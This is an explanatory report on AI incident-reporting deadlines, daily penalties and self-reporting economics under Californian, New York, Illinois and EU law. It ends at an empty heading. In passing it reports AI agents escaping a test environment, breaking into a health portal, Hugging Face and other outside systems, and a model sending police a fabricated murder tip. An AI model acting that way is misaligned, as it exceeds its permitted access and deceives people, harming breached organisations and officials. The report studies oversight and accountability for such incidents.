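# Daily penalties and hard deadlines for AI incident disclosure

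## How reporting deadlines and daily penalties work

Several governments now require companies that build advanced AI systems to report certain safety incidents to a public authority. This is a disclosure duty, a legal duty to give information to a regulator, affected people or the public. Some disclosure duties set a hard deadline, such as 72 hours, while others require a report only "without undue delay". Some also carry a daily penalty, a sum that grows each day until the duty is met. California's AI law allows 15 days for most of the incidents it covers and 24 hours where someone faces imminent death or serious injury, and New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours from the start of 2027 (Fischer and Presta, *AI Goes Off Script*, 2026).

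Whether reporting deadlines and daily penalties work is an open question. They might make developers report incidents, test results and safety failures faster. They might also make the reports more honest, or they might make them less honest, because a company short of time can file early and say little, or decide not to file.

Delays in reporting an incident matter first to those it affected. In 2026 an AI agent from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach before telling the government, in an email to a general public inbox. Unless the portal's operators had noticed something themselves, they had no reason during that month to look for the weakness the agent had used.

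Late disclosure also delays other developers' searches for similar incidents. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), about three cases in its own test records in which its Claude models had entered the real systems of outside organisations. It urged other labs to search their records too. Matias and Zhang (2026) report in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that after OpenAI's incident, developers across the industry quickly found similar ones that nobody had discovered or disclosed. Those searches would presumably have started later if OpenAI had waited another month to disclose.

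Some uses of a report are less urgent. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists preventing repeat incidents, identifying new risks, evaluating safety measures and estimating risks for insurers. An insurer can wait for a good report, but the owner of a breached server can't. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests letting agencies share anonymised findings with other developers, which they can do only once they have a report.

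### Four moments and two lags

Four moments matter for a disclosure duty: when the incident occurs, when the developer discovers it, when the developer determines that the law requires a report, and when the developer sends the report. The detection lag is the time from occurrence to discovery. The reporting lag is the time from discovery to the report, including the time the developer takes to determine that a report is required.

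Public criticism tends to conflate the detection lag with the reporting lag. In July 2026, an Anthropic model under test submitted an invented tip about an unsolved murder to Philadelphia police, who later criticised the company for taking two months to report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). But Anthropic detected the tip only in late September, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026), and told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The detection lag was therefore between seven weeks and three months, and the reporting lag was between one week and a little over two. A 72-hour deadline running from discovery would have brought the notice forward by four to thirteen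 days, but it would not have shortened the detection lag.

Detection lags can be much longer than this. Anthropic's July search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts, the logs of what a model did in a test, but left out some that it should have included. The company noticed the gap in August, and *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the missing transcripts contained a fourth break-in, from January. The detection lag was about seven months, even though the company was actively looking. Automated monitoring also misses some incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

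A company can also determine that an incident isn't reportable, in which case no deadline starts. OpenAI's escaped agents went on to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in what was probably the best-known AI incident of the year. California officials said it fell below the state's mandatory reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that EU law required this, but Fischer and Presta think the legal definition arguably left the incident out because nobody died and no critical infrastructure failed. When careful readers disagree like this, a company can conclude in good faith that it owes no report.

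A broader definition would require companies to report more of these cases. But the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that overly broad mandatory reporting triggers could discourage companies from voluntarily sharing early-warning signals, including near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not).

### What starts the deadline

A deadline's trigger is the event that starts it running, and the choice of trigger can matter more than the number of days. In a hypothetical case with a 15-day deadline, an incident occurs on day 0, and the developer discovers it on day 60, determines on day 75 that the law covers it, and reports it on day 80. If the deadline runs from occurrence, the report was due on day 15 and is 65 days late. If it runs from discovery, the report was due on day 75 and is five days late. If it runs from determination, the report is due on day 90 and is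 ten days early.

Of these triggers, only an occurrence trigger, which starts the clock when the incident happens, pushes companies to detect incidents sooner. California uses one for companies that test automated vehicles on public roads, which must report a collision within ten days of the event, according to Abraham, Chen and colleagues in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). This seems fair for crashes, which are hard to miss. But if an AI agent quietly reaches an outside server, an occurrence trigger could put the company in breach before anyone knew there was something to report.

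Under a discovery trigger, time spent on legal review counts toward the reporting deadline. A determination trigger largely lets the company control when the deadline starts, so a long review doesn't use up its reporting time. Legislators can narrow this difference with an objective test. Florida's breach notification statute, published by the Florida Senate as *Security of confidential personal information*, gives companies 30 days from "the determination of the breach or reason to believe a breach occurred". A regulator can then argue that the company had reason to believe a breach occurred long before it made a determination. The state's earlier law, also published by the Florida Senate, allowed 45 days after determination.

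Without a hard deadline, there is no fixed day on which a report becomes late. The EU, for example, requires companies to report serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models "without undue delay", but the law states no period, as *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out. A regulator can still punish a slow report under such a rule, but must first establish how much of the delay was undue. This makes a daily penalty awkward to apply, because someone has to decide which day it starts.

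### Kinds of time-based penalty

The simplest penalty for lateness is a one-off fine. If its amount is fixed, a company owes the same after one day as after a hundred, so once the deadline has passed the fine gives no further reason to hurry. (A regulator with discretion over the amount can restore some of that reason by fining long delays more heavily.)

Under other statutes, each day of delay is a new violation. If the maximum penalty per violation is *m*, a company that is *n* days late could owe up to *n* × *m*. An authority or court usually sets the sum after the delay has ended, and may settle on much less than the maximum. The total can also depend on how many incidents are counted. Hoefer describes an Anthropic model that filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US government website across May and August 2026. Counting these as twenty incidents instead of one could multiply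 the maximum penalty by twenty, and Sidhu and colleagues list how to count repeated failures among the field's unsolved problems.

With a forward-looking daily penalty, a regulator or court finds that information is missing, orders the company to hand it over by a certain date, and sets an amount for each day after that. The charge stops when the information arrives, and a company that obeys in time pays nothing. This is probably the clearest incentive to hurry that a penalty can give. But the regulator must already know that there is something to demand, so this penalty suits a withheld document, or a full report that should have followed a short notice, far better than an incident that nobody outside the company has heard of. Penalties that accrue by statute build up even while an incident is secret, though the growing sum may deter a company that is already late from disclosing it.

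How much pressure a penalty schedule puts on a company, and when, depends on its daily rate and any cap on the total. With a constant daily rate *r* and a maximum penalty *C*, the penalty after *n* days is the smaller of *r* × *n* and *C*, so it stops growing after *C*/*r* days. A cap protects companies from ruinous penalties for clerical failures, but if it is too low, the penalty reaches its maximum within days and then works like a one-off fine. Legislators can also make the daily rate rise over time, which keeps the penalty for a short delay small while making a long delay expensive.

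Some laws allow a cure period, during which a company can fix a violation and avoid the penalty. Florida's Digital Bill of Rights, a privacy law, lets the state's enforcement department grant 45 days, according to DataGuidance, a legal information service. A cure period makes sense for a defective form but not for an unreported incident, because if the period begins when the regulator complains, getting caught gives a company that hid an incident extra time to report it.

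Staged reporting, in which a company sends a short notice early and a full report later, better addresses the worry that companies need time to investigate. OpenAI's apology to Australia supports this approach, since the company admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner instead of waiting to complete its investigation. Florida's statute requires the first notice to include only a synopsis of events as they stand, the number of people "who were or potentially have been affected", a contact and a few practical details, and the company can add information at any time. Drafters must decide which filing stops the penalty. If any notice is enough, a company can file two vague lines and delay the rest indefinitely, unless the full report has its own deadline. If the law requires a complete report, the company must again finish its investigation by the deadline to avoid the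 penalty. Tight deadlines for either report also encourage over-reporting, in which companies file trivial or half-understood reports to avoid a penalty.

### Florida's schedule, worked through

Florida's statute, for example, requires a company to notify the state's Department of Legal Affairs of any breach that affects 500 or more people in Florida, and to notify the people affected. A company that misses the deadline owes $1,000 a day for the first 30 days of the violation, then $50,000 for each further 30-day period or part of one, up to 180 days. Beyond 180 days, the authorities can obtain a penalty of up to $500,000.

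| Days past the deadline | Calculation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 × $1,000 | $10,000 |
| 30 | 30 × $1,000 | $30,000 |
| 31 | $30,000 + $50,000 | $80,000 |
| 45 | $30,000 + $50,000 | $80,000 |
| 61 | $30,000 + 2 × $50,000 | $130,000 |
| 180 | $30,000 + 5 × $50,000 | $280,000 |
| 181 or more | no formula | up to $500,000 |

The penalty rises in steps. Day 31 costs $50,000 because part of a period counts as a whole one, and the next 29 days add nothing. A company that still has not reported on day 32 saves no money by reporting before day 60. A daily penalty of about $1,667 would add up to the same $50,000 over the period and keep some pressure on the company throughout. After day 180, the company risks owing a much larger sum, but the statute sets no amount for each further day.

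The days in the table are counted from the violation, so a company that is ten days late is at day 40 after determining that a breach took place. The earlier law had the same amounts, but the Florida Senate's text of it applies the $1,000 to "each day the breach goes undisclosed", which one could read as counting from an earlier date. Under both versions the penalty applies per breach, not per person, so a breach affecting 600 people carries the same penalty as one affecting six million.

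### Measuring speed and honesty

To measure how long a company took to report an incident, a regulator needs the date of discovery. Usually only the company can supply that date, and a company that is running late has an obvious reason to give a slightly later one. Time-stamped records help establish the date. Voluntary US federal guidance from October 2026 recommends tamper-resistant logs, as Hoefer notes, although the logs are meant for reconstructing what agents did.

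Even with good dates, average reporting times can mislead because they include only the incidents that companies report. Suppose companies report five incidents after 2, 4, 6, 60 and 90 days, an average of about 32 days. If fear of a new penalty then keeps the two slowest from reporting, the average falls to four days. Reporting appears eight times faster only because two of the five incidents go unreported.

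Counts of recent incidents have a milder version of the same problem, because the slow reports have not arrived yet. Abraham and colleagues borrow a correction from epidemiology. They estimate from past cases how long reports take to arrive, then scale up the latest counts. If only 40% of incidents usually surface within a month, eight reports for last month suggest about twenty incidents. In their data on automated vehicles, drawn from press coverage, the average delay was 170 days. The method corrects for late reports but not for reports that never arrive.

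Reporting is more honest when companies conceal fewer incidents and file complete, accurate reports. A simple count of reports is a poor measure of concealment because it also rises when AI systems fail more often, more people use them, monitoring improves or companies over-report. Researchers need a second, independent record. Abraham and colleagues compared a public database of press-reported AI incidents with the crash reports that California requires. The database had at most four automated-vehicle incidents in a month, while the state's records had as many as 22 collisions, and the two series were only weakly correlated (0.12). Shifting one series by up to six months did not raise the correlation much, so delay was not the main explanation. The comparison shows how much press coverage misses, though many of the extra collisions may be minor, and the companies themselves file the state's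 reports.

One can estimate how many incidents are missing from two lists by checking how much the lists overlap. If companies report 20 incidents, outsiders independently find 10, and five are on both lists, then companies reported half of what outsiders found. They therefore seem to report about half of all incidents, which would put the total at about 40. The estimate assumes that the lists are independent. If companies mostly report what they expect outsiders to find, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. GovAI credits outsiders, including independent researchers, breached companies and government evaluators, as well as the developers, with bringing the recent AI incidents to light.

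Searching the developers' own logs is more direct. After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found no further case as serious. An outside auditor with the same access could compare the results of such a search with what the company had reported. The dates on internal messages would help the auditor tell whether the company had concealed an unreported incident or had never noticed it, and so had not lied about it.

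Completeness and accuracy are easier to check once someone else has investigated. According to Fischer and Presta, the EU's AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face insufficient and opened its own investigation. Later corrections are weak evidence of dishonesty, since staged reports exist to allow them. Gaps in a public account can also have good reasons. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic left out the names of the organisations involved and some details, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It said it had notified each government agency concerned, so a fair test of honesty would look at what those agencies received.

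## What AI laws require and what lateness costs

By January 2027, California, New York, Illinois and the EU will all require AI developers to report safety incidents. The rules set hard deadlines ranging from 24 hours to 15 days, but none imposes a daily penalty for a late incident report itself. New York and Illinois impose daily penalties for an overdue registration form, and the EU can impose them when a company ignores certain orders about some of its AI products.

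### Which incidents the American states cover

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, came first, and the New York and Illinois laws take most of their wording from it. SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents by a deadline, but only "large" ones, with over $500 million in revenue in the previous year, face a civil penalty if they don't. New York and Illinois use the same computing and revenue thresholds.

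The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident
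- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Only the last of these can be a near miss. Stealing a model's weights would not by itself be reportable if nobody was hurt. The drafters seem to have had property damage in mind at some point, because SB 53's whistleblower section defines the same term separately and counts the theft of weights if it damages property. The narrower reporting definition helps explain why California officials thought the Hugging Face break-in fell short of the threshold.

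### Three deadlines and their triggers

SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from "discovering the critical safety incident" to tell California's Office of Emergency Services. The 15 days seem to start when the developer discovers the event, but a developer could argue that they start only once it knows the event meets the definition of a critical safety incident, so time spent on legal review would not count.

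New York's governor signed a first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment with the final text in March 2026, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives companies 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that one has occurred or learn facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. The statute joins these triggers with "or" and does not add "whichever is earlier". The state will presumably insist on the earlier one, but a company that took three weeks to make its determination could argue that the 72 hours began only then.

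The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026, closed this gap by running the 72 hours only from the facts that support a reasonable belief. The report goes to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. Of the three triggers, this one leaves a developer the least room to delay the start of the deadline.

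All three laws shorten the limit to 24 hours when a developer discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The developer must give that notice to an authority suited to the emergency, such as the police. Wiley Rein's lawyers read New York's law as also requiring the 72-hour report to the state.

A company can meet the deadline with a report of a few sentences. The states' reporting forms must cover the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later may file an amended report, but none of the three laws requires it to. New York's new AI office, within the Department of Financial Services, can consider further requirements, including information after an incident, and could use that power to add a second deadline.

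The forms must ask when the incident happened, but they need not ask when the developer discovered it. Without the discovery date, an agency can calculate the time from incident to report but not the time from discovery to report, which is what the deadline limits. The public will know even less, because all three states exempt the reports from public records laws. Each state will publish anonymised, aggregated information once a year, starting in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois, but no provision requires these publications to include how long companies took to report.

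### What a late report costs in the three states

In California, a large frontier developer that fails to report as required faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, "dependent upon the severity of the violation". Only the attorney general can sue for it. New York and Illinois have the same maximum for a first violation and allow up to $3 million for each later one. Older summaries of New York's law can give outdated maximums. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 set them at $10 million and $30 million, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* (2025).

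None of the three statutes makes each day of delay a separate violation, so the natural reading is that one late report is one violation. An attorney general could argue that a longer delay is more severe and seek a larger penalty, but only up to the cap.

The caps are also small compared with the revenue of the companies they apply to. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 53 minutes. If it had no earlier violations and missed the deadline for the same incident in all three states, it would owe at most $3 million.

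The laws separately prohibit a frontier developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The maximum penalty is the same as for a missing report. A large developer that reported late and then misdescribed the incident could probably be penalized for two violations, for a total of up to $2 million in California and up to $4 million in New York or Illinois.

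### New York's $1,000 a day

New York's law does contain a daily penalty, but it applies to disclosure statements rather than incident reports. A large frontier developer must file a statement with the state giving its names, addresses, major owners and three contacts, and must renew it every two years. If the developer doesn't file the statement or correct false information in it, the AI office can charge $1,000 a day after giving notice and holding a hearing. The statute sets no cap on the total. Illinois copied the provision but requires annual renewal.

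The $1,000 daily penalty matches Florida's initial rate for a late breach notice. It is tiny for a frontier developer and would take almost three years to reach $1 million. But both states also let the attorney general seek up to $1 million from a large developer that fails to transmit a required document, and Wiley Rein's lawyers count the disclosure statement among these. A company that files that statement, which lists its contacts, 30 days late could owe up to $1,030,000, slightly more than the maximum for a first failure to report a critical safety incident.

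A daily penalty is practical for registration because the state knows which companies should have registered and can see from its own files which have not, so it can pick the day the penalty starts. This doesn't explain why legislators left the daily penalty out for incident reports that turn out to be late.

### The EU's deadlines

The EU's AI Act has separate reporting rules for AI models and for the products built on them, which it calls AI systems. Article 55 covers providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as having systemic risk. These providers must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises AI, but Article 55 sets no hard deadline.

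The hard deadlines for models come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in 2025. A company that signs it commits to sending a first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach (including the theft of model weights), ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The company also commits to sending updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

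The Code's design for staged reporting is much better than the American one because it also sets deadlines for the later reports. It covers more incidents too. A developer would have to report a theft of model weights that injured nobody within five days in the EU, but might never have to report it in California. However, the Code binds only its signatories, and missing one of its deadlines does not automatically violate the Act. The Commission would still have to show that the delay was undue, though it could presumably cite the Code as evidence of what the industry considers feasible.

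Article 73 puts similar deadlines into the Act itself, but for providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or biometric identification. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), one aim of the reports is to give early warning to the national authorities that receive them. Providers must report immediately, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of an incident, or two days in urgent cases, according to the law firm Freshfields. The training company AI CERTs gives the limit for a death as ten days.

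Article 73 probably has little effect for now, because few providers will have a system that the law treats as high-risk until the duties for such systems apply. In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus, and A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that the final text postpones those duties. Tech Jack Solutions, writing before the law was final, gave 2 December 2027 as the new date for uses such as employment and biometrics.

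### Whether the Commission can fine model providers by the day

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 101*, it can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for an intentional or negligent infringement. The same maximum applies to a provider that ignores a request for information or answers it misleadingly. For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, 3% is $300 million, a hundred times the combined maximum it would face for a first late report in the three American states.

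Article 101 also lists what the Commission should consider "in fixing the amount of the fine or periodic penalty payment". "Periodic penalty payment" is the EU's term for a daily penalty that pushes a company to obey. But the powers listed in the same article include only fines, and the article sets no daily rate, maximum or starting date. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure for these cases, mentions periodic penalty payments several times in its rules on limitation periods but doesn't supply the missing details. It could hardly do so, since Article 101 authorises it to settle procedure, not to create new penalties.

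So the Commission apparently cannot impose a daily penalty on a company in its role as the provider of a general-purpose model. The duration of an infringement is still a factor in setting the fine, although no formula links days to euros. The Commission also has five years to impose a fine, and for continuing conduct that period begins only on the day the conduct ends. If withholding a report is continuing conduct, which seems likely, a company can't escape a fine by hiding an incident for five years.

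The procedure for an Article 101 fine is slow compared with a 72-hour deadline. The Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. A company can also ask for more time to answer an information request if it does so before the time limit expires and gives reasons. These are ordinary protections for a company that may owe hundreds of millions, but they mean the fine comes long after a prompt report would have helped.

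The rules for AI systems are different. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office exclusive supervision of systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and of systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. A developer's own chatbot would normally be in the first group. CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists exceptions, including systems for law enforcement and border management.

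For the systems it supervises, the AI Office does have a daily penalty. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75c*, it can impose periodic penalty payments to make a company submit to an investigation, answer a formal information request, take corrective action or obey a decision that it has broken the Act. The maximum for each day is 5% of "the average daily income or worldwide annual turnover" of the previous financial year. The wording is clumsy, and read literally it might allow 5% of a whole year's turnover for each day, but the sensible reading is 5% of an average day's turnover. With $10 billion in revenue, the calculation is:

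$10 billion ÷ 365 × 5% ≈ $1.37 million a day

The daily penalty is forward-looking, running from a date the AI Office sets in its decision, not from the day the company missed its reporting deadline. To use it for a missing incident report, the AI Office would first have to learn of the incident and find that the company had broken the Act.

Article 75c also lets the AI Office fine a company for breaking any applicable provision of the Act, up to 3% of turnover or €15 million under the scale in Article 99. That would include a late report under Article 73, once the duty applies. But the maximum fine for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a request is lower, at 1% or €7.5 million. A company that refuses to answer a formal request therefore risks a daily penalty and a fine of up to 3%, while one that gives a prompt but misleading answer may risk only a fine of up to 1%. The AI Office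 could argue that a misleading answer doesn't comply with the request, so the daily penalty would continue. But until it notices that the answer is misleading, a company under pressure has more reason to answer quickly than accurately.

The distinction between models and systems could also matter. If an incident involves a public chatbot, the AI Office can probably demand documents and impose a penalty of $1.37 million for each day they are late. If it happens while a developer is testing a model internally, with no product involved, the Commission seems able to use only the fines in Article 101.

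### Deadlines for evaluations and safety frameworks

Test results and safety plans have separate deadlines, most of which depend on the developer's actions rather than on incidents. In all three American states, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. In the report, a large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The EU's Code of Practice similarly ties the timing of a report on a model's risks to when the model is placed on the market.

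A launch date is a useful trigger because it is public. If a model is on sale and the developer's website has no transparency report, a journalist can quickly establish the violation without access to the company's logs. A report's completeness is harder to judge, since developers may redact trade secrets and security details. They must describe and justify the redactions where possible and keep the unredacted text for five years.

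The trigger is weak because a company can run a powerful model internally for months without deploying it. During that time, the states rely on confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, which large developers must submit every three months or on another reasonable schedule. California lets the developer set the alternative schedule, while New York requires its AI office to agree to it. A bad test result could therefore take up to three months to reach a regulator, or longer under an alternative schedule, unless the event behind it was also a critical safety incident.

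Large developers must also publish a frontier AI framework, which explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and review it at least once a year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Illinois delays its framework requirement until 2028. Missing any of these deadlines can cost up to $1 million for a first violation, again with no daily penalty.

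From 2028, Illinois will also require a yearly independent audit, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The statute requires the audit to test compliance with "this Section", which covers frameworks, transparency reports and false statements. The incident deadlines are in a different section, although Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the audit as testing compliance with the whole Act. An auditor might still address late reports indirectly, because a framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and the company must follow its framework. But Illinois missed an opportunity by not plainly telling auditors to check whether incident reports were on time.

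### Bills, plans and federal demands

Two American bills contain much larger daily penalties. The FRONTIER Act would require incident reports within 72 hours and would allow a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day. As in the EU, the daily penalty would be for disobeying an order, in this case an emergency order, and not for reporting late.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a different approach in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025. Developers of advanced systems would have to join a federal testing programme and hand over information on request. Violations would cost at least $1 million a day, even if a delay was short or innocent. The bill focuses more on evaluations than on incidents, and it is the clearest American attempt to set a daily penalty for withholding evaluations. Neither proposal has become law.

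Australia's government plans time limits for reporting AI incidents, but the plan sets no legal deadline for developers until it becomes law. The White House's AI task force has demanded that companies disclose incidents immediately. Unlike a 72-hour deadline, this demand doesn't specify when a report becomes late, and without a statute it carries no fine of its own.

Voluntary federal guidance could still become binding under state law for developers that opt in. California and New York allow their agencies to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting standards are equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead. If it fails to meet that standard, it violates the state law, and a large developer faces penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois has the same mechanism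 but also requires the federal standard to include independent audits, so one is less likely to qualify.

### The cost of being 30 days late

The table gives the most that a developer with $10 billion in worldwide annual revenue could owe for missing a deadline by 30 days, assuming a single incident, document or order. For the EU's periodic penalty, the 30 days run from the date in the AI Office's decision. At $1.37 million a day, that penalty would take about 219 days to reach the maximum fine. These amounts are legal maximums, not predictions. The New York and Illinois laws have not yet taken effect, so no developer can have paid a penalty under them.

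| Law or proposal | What is 30 days late | Maximum cost | Does it grow each day? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Incident report | $1 million | No |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Incident report | $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from 2027) | Incident report | $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation | No |
| New York and Illinois | Disclosure statement | $30,000, plus up to $1 million for a first violation, in each state | Only the $30,000 |
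| EU, Articles 55 and 101 | Incident report by a model provider | $300 million | No, but duration affects the fine |
| EU, Articles 73 and 75c (once high-risk duties apply) | Incident report on a system that the AI Office supervises | $300 million | No |
| EU, Article 75c | Obeying an order about such a system | About $41 million, plus any fine | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Obeying an emergency order | $300 million per violation | Yes |
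| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Joining the testing programme or handing over information | At least $30 million, with no stated maximum | Yes |
| Australia's plan and the White House demand | Incident report | No penalty in law | No |

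## What economic models of self-reporting predict

A company that has found a reportable incident can weigh the cost of reporting it against the likely cost of keeping quiet. Economists have modelled choices like this since the 1990s, in areas including pollution, data breaches and money laundering. Their models suggest that a modest daily penalty can hurry a company that was going to report anyway, but that getting a company to report something it would rather hide takes a much larger penalty or a good chance of exposure.

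### The price of confessing

Kaplow and Shavell (1994) set out the basic model in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. People can gain from an act that harms others. An authority examines each person with probability *p*, and anyone it catches pays a sanction *s*. Those who confess before being examined pay a smaller sanction *r* and avoid examination. In the simplest version, people know these numbers and care only about average costs, and examiners never make mistakes. Someone who has committed the act confesses if *r* is no more than *p* × *s*. With a sanction of $10 million and a 30% chance of examination, offenders confess only if the smaller sanction is $3 million or less. If examiners miss half of the offences they examine, that limit falls to $1.5 million.

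If the penalty for confessing (*r*) equals the probability of being caught (*p*) times the penalty for those who are caught (*s*), deterrence is unchanged, because the expected penalty is the same with or without a confession. But the authority saves money because it does not have to investigate people who have confessed. Kaplow and Shavell mention in a footnote that early reports can also reduce harm, as when a company reports a toxic spill in time for others to contain it. This may be the main benefit for AI incidents, but they leave it out of their equations.

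The discount for confessing has to be *s* × (1 − *p*), or $7 million in the example, so it should be largest when the authority has little evidence. Kaplow and Shavell thought real discounts were "often modest" even where punishment was far from certain.

In their model, the authority chooses both *r* and *s*. Legislators writing AI laws have much less control over what a developer loses by reporting. A developer that reports an incident to California on time owes no late penalty, but it may lose customers and face lawsuits.

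### When reporting an AI incident pays

A simple version of the model fits this case. Suppose that reporting an incident costs a developer *R* in reputation and liability. If the developer conceals the incident, it comes out anyway with probability *q*, and then costs *R* plus a penalty *F*. Reporting pays if *R* is no more than *q* × (*R* + *F*), which means that

*F* ≥ *R* × (1 − *q*) / *q*

If *R* is $20 million and one concealed incident in five comes out, the penalty must reach $80 million. If four in five come out, $5 million is enough. One can also fix the penalty and ask how likely exposure has to be:

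| Penalty for concealment | Chance of exposure needed, if *R* is $20 million |
|---|---|
| $1 million (California's maximum) | 95% |
| $3 million (a first violation in all three states) | 87% |
| $80 million | 20% |
| $300 million (the EU maximum for a developer with $10 billion in revenue) | 6% |

The American maximum penalties therefore give developers little incentive to report honestly unless concealment almost always fails. The EU's maximum could give them a strong incentive if they expect the Commission to impose a penalty close to it.

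Lowering *R* also encourages reporting. The three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. If that cut *R* to $2 million, a $1 million penalty would be enough whenever the chance of exposure was above 67%. Confidentiality may therefore encourage more reporting than the penalty does.

Laube and Böhme (2015) reach the same condition in *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities*. Their model has two firms with connected computer systems, so a breach at one can spread to the other. Each firm decides how much to spend on security and whether to report the breaches it detects. The authority uses the reports to help other firms protect themselves, but reporting brings a disclosure cost in lost reputation and paperwork. The authority also audits firms at random, finds every breach at the firms it audits, and sanctions those that went unreported. Firms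 report if the probability of an audit is at least

disclosure cost / (disclosure cost + sanction)

In this model, only audits can uncover a breach, so without them even an enormous fine has no effect. If the sanction equals the disclosure cost, the authority must audit half of all firms. Laube and Böhme calculate that this would require over 40,000 audits in Germany, which had about 80,000 companies with more than 50 employees.

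Frontier AI is easier to audit in one respect, because so few companies train models on this scale and earn over $500 million a year that a regulator could audit every one. But in Laube and Böhme's model, auditors never miss anything, which is hard to imagine at a company with hundreds of millions of transcripts.

Laube and Böhme are pessimistic about reporting laws in general. In their model, such a law reduces total costs only if breaches spread easily, disclosure is cheap, firms detect most breaches, and the authority's advice works. They had no empirical evidence that the advice works. The AI incidents of 2026 provide a little, since other developers found similar incidents soon after OpenAI's disclosure in July. However, those developers learned of it from a public statement, not from a regulator.

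### How a daily penalty buys speed

A developer that will report in any case may still gain *b* for each day it waits, perhaps because its lawyers want more time. Any daily penalty above *b* makes it report by the deadline. If *b* is $50,000 and the daily penalty is $60,000, each day past the deadline costs the company a net $10,000.

Modest daily penalties can make companies report sooner, but they do little to make a company report an incident it means to hide. Over a full year, the same $60,000 a day adds up to about $22 million, far below the $80 million needed when one incident in five comes out. The penalty would have to run for more than three and a half years to reach that sum.

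Daily penalties don't always speed up disclosure, because the gain from waiting may come all at once. If ten days' silence gets a company past a product launch and is worth $5 million, the penalty has to exceed $500,000 a day to deter it, and a $1 million cap on the total would make the penalty too small at any daily rate. A daily penalty also gives a company no reason to report before the deadline, so a developer that gains from waiting would use all of California's 15 days.

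By this reasoning, New York's penalty of $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement looks more sensible. A company gains almost nothing by delaying a form that lists its names and addresses, so even a small penalty may exceed that gain, *b*.

### The trap for companies that are already late

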